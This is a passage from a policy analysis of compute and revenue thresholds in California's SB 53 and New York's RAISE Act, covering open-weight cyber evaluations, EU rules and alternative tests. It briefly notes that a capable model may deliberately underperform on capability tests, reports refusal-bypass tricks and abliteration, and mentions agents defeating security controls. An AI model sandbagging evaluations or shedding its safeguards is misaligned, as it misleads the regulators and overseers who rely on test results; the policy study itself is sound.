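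For hacking, there is better evidence that the gap has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index, so the gap may have narrowed less than the institute's figures imply.

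Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concludes that controllable frontier models are losing their lead over openly available ones. It also suggests that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests but generalize less well.

A covered company must publish a framework for managing the risks of its frontier models, but within half a year a developer without that duty may publish the weights of a model with similar abilities. The covered company still cannot dismiss a risk because another model, such as Kimi, would give the same answer. The exclusion for publicly available information applies only to sources "other than a foundation model".

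### What independent evaluators found

The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

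The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

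UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. The test network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target. The result is serious, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could cause a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 casualties, as the statutory definition of a catastrophe requires.

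The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it shows that the model's safeguards are weak but not that the model could help an expert or anyone else make a weapon.

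Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how the request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals, but it never refused on ten tasks that simply asked it to build a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. According to an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, Chinese models have consistently weak safeguards, and one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. GLM-5.2's refusals are an improvement, but refusals are much less useful in a model whose weights anyone can change.

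### Why a release of weights is different

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after release. The developer can monitor requests, add a filter to block dangerous ones, ban a customer, or withdraw the model. It can therefore still respond if it discovers months later that the model is better at designing weapons than it thought.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can stop distributing them and release a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies other people already have. Those people can run the model without the developer's filters and can remove its built-in refusals through abliteration or further training. CAISI therefore treats the results of its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

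The timing of the framework duty therefore matters more for an open-weight developer. Suppose a company crosses the compute line in 2027 with $300 million in revenue, publishes the weights, and passes $500 million in 2028. Its framework is due in January 2029. By then, a framework could still improve monitoring and filters for a closed model, but it would be too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

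The Working Group advised legislators to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do. An open-weight release cannot be recalled, but it adds little risk if an equally capable open-weight model is already available. The releases that matter most by this standard are those that give the public abilities no earlier open-weight model offered, and only a few developers make them.

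### What these developers publish voluntarily

Among the developers of leading open-weight models, Amazon published a safety framework before California's law existed. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is publicly known to have published a comparable document. According to CAISI, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores but reported no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

Moonshot has disclosed more about cybersecurity risk. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training while preserving the model's ability to write ordinary code. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier calls this section of the announcement unusually frank, but notes that nobody outside the company could check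 its figures until Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Moonshot's standard is weaker than it sounds because the absolute frontier includes closed models, which people can use only through a company that may block or ban them. An open-weight model can stay below that frontier and still give unmonitored users new abilities. Moonshot had also already published the weights of Kimi K3, which had shown some skill at attacking networks, and it cannot withdraw them.

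Larger companies' voluntary frameworks don't guarantee good practice either. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A legal duty would have required all seven to describe their approach and follow it, though it would not by itself have made the other four test more thoroughly.

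### Does danger follow ability or sales?

The critics are right that revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic, a company with many times Z.ai's revenue, had released four months earlier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index.

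However, these examples don't support the trade groups' proposal to remove the revenue test. Without it, the laws would probably still exempt GLM-5.2, Ergo and DeepSeek's models because they took so little compute to train. The trade groups' argument that the law should consider a model's risk and not its developer's size is an argument against both the revenue and compute tests. For now, removing the revenue test would mainly affect a few well-funded laboratories, and possibly Moonshot and Z.ai.

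Investors can support an AI company for years while it waits for sales. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, and Z.ai's market value was about 600 times its 2025 revenue. These examples weaken a possible defense of the revenue test, which is that a company able to pay for a run of 10^26 operations will soon have either revenue or a rich parent company. That has been true of the five companies that probably count as large frontier developers, but they all sell products or belong to groups that do.

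Small frontier developers must still publish transparency reports, as defenders of the revenue test point out, but these need not mention a model's dangers. Incident reports and California's whistleblower rules are more useful because they can alert the state to a serious problem. None of these rules requires a small developer to tell the public before a release whether it has tested for dangerous capabilities, and the acts set no fine for a small developer that ignores its reporting duties.

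The cost of compliance is a better argument for exempting small companies in general than for exempting small frontier developers. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that start-ups often have no general counsel or policy staff. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. But that law applies to ordinary businesses that handle personal data, few of which could pay for a frontier training run.

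Perault and Ramaswamy also claimed that the state proposals of the time would force every open-source developer to comply. That was never true of the RAISE Act, which even in its original form applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

A badly designed rule could threaten the benefits of open models. Mozilla describes speech models for the Māori language, a tool that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal, and a Swiss national model released with its data and code. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open-weight models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Moonshot argues they also help organizations find flaws in old software that gets little attention. Openness also makes independent checks easier, though usually only after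 release. For example, CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers.

A framework duty for low-revenue frontier developers would affect almost none of this. A model with 3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, would need more than 5,000 trillion training tokens to cross the compute threshold. Developers covered by the duty could still publish weights, but they would have to explain how they assess catastrophic risk before deciding to release a model, and then follow the process they described.

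The burden on open-weight developers could still go beyond paperwork. An open-weight developer cannot promise to monitor users or block dangerous requests, so its framework would have to rely on steps taken before release, such as testing the model and filtering its training data. If the tests went badly, it might have to keep the weights private or weaken the model, while a closed developer with the same results could release its model behind filters. This reflects a real difference in what each can do if its first assessment turns out to be wrong, though some open-weight developers would consider it unfair.

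## Who can move the lines and what could replace them

The California and New York statutes both contain the 10^26 and $500 million figures, so only a new act of the legislature can change them. Officials in both states can recommend changes. New York officials can also write rules on how to apply the figures.

### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must recommend whether and how to update three definitions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover frontier developers that are well resourced.

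The department has grounds to recommend changing at least two of the definitions, because the first misses some leading Claude models and the third leaves out well-funded laboratories that have no sales.

The first recommendations had not appeared by early December 2026, as far as public sources show. In August, the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the January due date but no filing.

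Even a prompt recommendation would take about a year to become law. A California bill passed in September 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. By then, more than four years would have passed since President Biden's executive order used the 10^26 figure. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* expresses doubt that the department can persuade the legislature, and predicts that the law will need repeated updates as training becomes more efficient.

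The legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing a formula into the law that lowers the compute line automatically, but it would be hard to choose the rate. Reason Foundation estimates that efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a line set at 10^26 in October 2023 should have fallen to about 1.9 × 10^25 by December 2026. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it should have fallen to about 3.4 × 10^23, which is a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A formula would therefore turn a disputed estimate into law, and any error in the rate would move the line further off every year.

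The department must weigh factors that conflict, including simplicity, early notice and outside verification. A compute threshold gives companies earlier notice, but outsiders can check revenue more easily.

If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The department must also consider thresholds in international standards, but it does not have to adopt them.

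### The power the Attorney General nearly had

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined "large developer" from January 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The 10^26 test would have stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

The draft would have let the Attorney General lower the threshold for well-funded companies at the frontier, but not extend the law to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier, such as a small open-weight developer. If the Attorney General concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft called for a report to the legislature with a proposal.

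The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition by regulation and replaced it with a report from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The change is defensible because the definition determines who faces fines, and companies can reasonably want elected legislators to decide that. But it also makes updates slower. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a regulation in 2027.

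The July draft also addressed this problem in another way. A company qualified by training one model above 10^26 operations, but its safety protocol had to cover its other foundation models too. The company could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk if the protocol described how it did so. Under that design, Anthropic would have had to account for all its Claude models, whatever their size, without anyone moving the compute line. The rule would still have missed a company that never trained a model above the line. For companies already covered, this design seems better than a lower threshold because it doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve.

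The Joint California Policy Working Group had recommended a power to adjust the law's scope, according to Senator Wiener's statement in the July analysis. The group wanted compute combined with other measures, and advised legislators to allow for replacing the measure itself as well as changing its threshold. SB 53 leaves room for this because the department may recommend any change to the three definitions, including a capability test.

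### What New York provides

New York's review starts a year later and covers more. From 1 January 2028, the state's AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any", in the words of the New York State Senate. The office may suggest changes to any part of the act, but the act does not specify which factors it must weigh or require it to address the thresholds.

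The office can also adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^25 would contradict the statute, and a court would almost certainly strike it down. But the office could settle open questions about how to count operations, what gross revenue includes and when an investor has control. For a company near either threshold, such a rule could matter as much as a change to the threshold itself.

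*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the office's rules could also add reporting or publication requirements. If the office required covered companies to report their total training compute, the state would gain reliable figures for setting a new threshold, though it would still have none from companies outside the act.

One state acting alone could change practice nationwide. Developers of frontier models operate in both states, so if California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations and New York did not, most affected companies would still have to meet California's rule. The two states would also no longer share the test that New York adopted when it dropped its own measure based on training cost.

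### The European Union's rebuttable line

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". This classifies it as a model with systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification, but the developer can later ask for a reassessment.

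The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

California has no equivalent of any of these three powers. Officials there could not bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations under the act even if they had proof that it could help build a weapon, and a developer could not have a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 exempted. The EU arrangement needs a regulator with enough technical staff to judge such arguments, and it gives companies less certainty, because a company whose models are below 10^25 cannot be sure that the Commission will leave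 them alone.

The EU test has no revenue condition, so it covers smaller companies such as Mistral, which appears to have no duties in California. But the EU's rules apply only to models that a developer places on the market, so they do not cover a laboratory that has trained a large model and released nothing.

### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a federal test that would cover developers who build models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish again recommended a compute threshold one-tenth of California's.

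The table applies the proposal and the EU's presumption to models discussed earlier. It uses Epoch AI's estimates or calculations based on the developers' own figures. The EU column assumes the developer offers each model in Europe.

| Developer and model | Framework duty under state law | Anthropic's June test | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude models between 10^25 and 10^26 | Company covered, these models not | Covered | Covered |
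| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25) | None on public evidence | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25) | None | Probably not, for lack of revenue and spending | Covered |
| Z.ai, GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25, low precision) | None on public evidence | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably covered |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | None | Not covered on this model | Not covered unless designated |

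The proposal would mainly add large companies. The 15,000 H100 chips Microsoft used for MAI-1-preview would perform 10^25 operations in about 19 days at 40 percent utilization, so that model probably crossed the lower compute threshold. Amazon's Ergo, if it has 55 billion active parameters, would cross it with about 30 trillion training tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model. Both companies easily meet the revenue threshold. The proposal would also cover the many smaller models that current large frontier developers sell.

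Anthropic's test would also drop a few developers, because it has no lighter duties for those that don't meet its financial condition. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research has basic duties in California now and would have none under the proposed federal rules. Whether it kept its California duties would depend on how far Congress overrode state law. Anthropic says Congress should override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the functions that Congress takes over.

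Efficiency gains would also offset a tenfold cut in the threshold. At the sixfold yearly gain, developers would need about 15 months to bring a model that once took 10^26 operations down to 10^25. At Reason Foundation's slower rate, it would take almost four and a half years. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests adding a capability-based threshold over time.

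### The dispute with David Sacks

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined much as in SB 53, and would override some state AI laws.

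David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's compute threshold the day after Politico's report. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticized the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (Mercer, 2026), Sacks said that 10^25 was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, and that compliance costs would favor rich laboratories over small rivals.

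Sacks has a point if the threshold is based on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million at October 2026 prices, which many start-ups can raise. Ten compliance staff, costing $3 million a year in total, would add about 16 percent to the cost of one such run but less than 2 percent to the cost of a run of 10^26. As chips improve and training budgets grow, a 10^25 threshold will exempt fewer and fewer companies that train their own models.

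The money condition addresses most of this concern. If the draft bill kept that part of the June framework, as the spokesperson's statement implies, it would apply to a start-up only if the company had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same compliance staff would cost 0.6 percent of sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* judged in June that the combined test captured only a small number of companies. Some start-ups will eventually grow past $500 million in revenue, but most of Silicon Valley will not.

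10^27 also looks too high for the models that matter here. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4, used about half that much compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times a 10^25 threshold. Some unreleased or undisclosed models may have reached 10^27, but that wouldn't mean every model at 10^25 is far behind.

Anthropic would both gain and lose from a lower threshold. Compliance would cost it less, relative to its size, than it would cost a smaller rival, and leading companies that ask for regulation are often suspected of seeking this advantage. But a lower threshold would also subject Anthropic's own models to legal duties that do not now apply to them.

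Other critics called the draft too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Their complaint was about the power to block a model, so it gives no reason to expect a different compute threshold in the revised draft.

### Other tests

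Legislators could also replace or supplement compute with a measure of something else. The table compares the main candidates with the present law.

| Test | What it measures | Who can verify it | When a company knows | Easiest way to avoid it | Whom it adds or drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, with a money condition | Training compute, plus revenue or spending | The developer; outsiders only roughly | Before training | Distill another company's model | Adds Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia; drops low-revenue developers |
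| Capability | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | Evaluators with access to the model | Late in training or after it | Test badly | Adds capable models of any size; drops weak ones |
| Research spending | Dollars a year | Accountants | When it sets its budget | Book the costs under another heading | Adds rich laboratories without sales; drops cheap, efficient ones |
| Any of several triggers | Several figures at once | Depends on the trigger | Usually before training | Stay below every limit | Adds the most; drops nobody if it keeps the present test |
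| Named companies | Nothing fixed | Anyone who reads the list | When officials publish the list | Persuade the officials | Depends on the officials |

#### Capability

A capability test comes closest to serving the laws' purpose. For example, a law could use the browser-attack test that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute gave Kimi K3. A threshold of 30 percent would cover Kimi K3, which scored 32, and exempt GLM-5.2, which scored 24, but it would be hard to justify choosing 30 percent. Test writers would also have to replace the test as models mastered it or as its answers leaked into training data.

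Test results are easier to verify than compute in one respect, because an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. But a low score is weak evidence of safety. The developer may have given the model too little time or poor tools, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. A company that wanted to stay outside the law would have little reason to look hard for dangerous skills. It could also get a low score by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot says it did for cybersecurity, and in that case the law would have achieved its purpose.

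Because the scores come so late, a capability test works best as a second step after a compute line. Developers whose models cross the line would have to run the tests, and the results would determine which of them need a full framework. A low compute line would then be less of a burden, since a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would need only one round of testing.

#### Research spending

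Entity-based regulation applies the threshold to the company instead of the model. If a company spends enough on AI research in a year, it must have a safety framework that covers everything it does, including experiments, internal use and models of any size. Distilling a smaller model or using a more efficient algorithm would not exempt the company unless its total spending also fell below the threshold. This approach suits risks that arise inside a laboratory before it has a product.

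Which companies a spending test covers would depend heavily on the threshold. If Safe Superintelligence spent the roughly $3 billion it has raised evenly over four years, its $750 million a year would be above a $500 million line but below Anthropic's $1 billion line. A spending test also doesn't account for cheap ways to reach the frontier, so it probably wouldn't cover a company as small as Z.ai.

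Accountants can audit research spending, but companies can shift the reported figure more easily than they can shift revenue. The same chips train models and serve customers, so a company has to decide how much of their cost to count as research. If it buys $3 billion of chips and writes them off over five years, only $600 million a year may show up as an expense. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have counted capital spending as well, which largely solves this. The 2026 version mentions only research and development.

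#### Several triggers joined by "or"

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows that a company's size can be measured in many ways. Its criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, training with more than 10^26 operations, and more than 500 people employed in AI work. It also has a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems, and it would let a commission adjust the compute figure by regulation.

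If a law covered any company that met one of those six criteria, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI would qualify on the money they have raised, and Z.ai would qualify on its market value. A company would have to stay below all six limits to avoid the law, which is much harder than staying below one. That would ease some observers' worry, reported by Brookings, that companies will train just below 10^26 operations or restructure to stay below the revenue threshold.

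The same breadth would catch companies that train no advanced models. An advertising firm might have 500 people working on AI, and a hospital software company might earn $500 million from products that use other companies' models. A list of alternative criteria therefore needs at least one further condition that every company must meet. In Anthropic's test, a company must meet the compute condition and either the revenue or the spending condition.

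#### Naming companies

The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 in effect covers the companies that agreed to it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six that had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Because SpaceX owns xAI, the list includes all five probable large frontier developers. It also includes Nvidia, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

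Such a list shows which companies are covered without anyone having to count operations. But it can miss a laboratory that makes a breakthrough after the list is written, and companies have a reason to lobby over whether they are on it. A statute that named companies might also face a challenge under the US Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular parties without a trial. A duty to publish a document is probably not a punishment, but states could avoid the argument by letting an agency designate companies under published criteria, with a right of appeal. The European Commission designates models in a similar way.

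### Live proposals

A draft bill in the House of Representatives copies California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. If enacted, it would cover hardly any new companies, because developers of frontier models already operate in the states that have these laws. It would have a larger effect on future changes to the thresholds, because California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with the 10^26 figure wherever that was consistent with SB 53's purposes. The department could still argue that a threshold that misses leading models is inconsistent with those purposes.

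OpenAI's proposals concern duties more than coverage. Its federal plan of June 2026 sets out obligations, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan explains how it would override state law in far more detail than it defines its thresholds. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's August request to California, which also concerns duties more than coverage. Extending SB 53 to models in training and evaluation would not add any companies, since a developer already counts from the first day of a qualifying run. It would cover more of those companies' activities, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators would need to say whether a model in training counts as a frontier model before it has used 10^26 operations.

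Governor Newsom's plan of 18 November is broader than any of these. It resulted from California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September after reports that people had tried to make biological weapons with AI products and that AI agents had defeated security controls. According to the Governor of California, the plan recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing during training and after release, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

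The published list of recommendations contains no compute or revenue figure. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include a two-person start-up that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model, and the state probably doesn't want to send independent testers to a company like that. The announcement also mentions oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests some limit. Whoever turns the plan into a bill will have to choose that limit, and it could differ between duties. A low compute threshold might suit a basic testing standard. A spending threshold fits a cap on AI-led research better, because a company could automate its research with many models that were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

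Newsom's final term ends in early January 2027, so a new governor and legislature will decide what to do with the plan. The Department of Technology's first report is due at about the same time. The department is part of the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the plan, so the report and the plan may well agree.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report treats which companies to cover as an early choice that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too soon can lock in bad policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 partly as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. On that view, a narrow definition both leaves models uncovered and limits this evidence. The state receives risk summaries only from large frontier developers, and only about models above 10^26 operations, so its own files will contain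 little evidence on whether models below that threshold are dangerous enough to justify lowering it.
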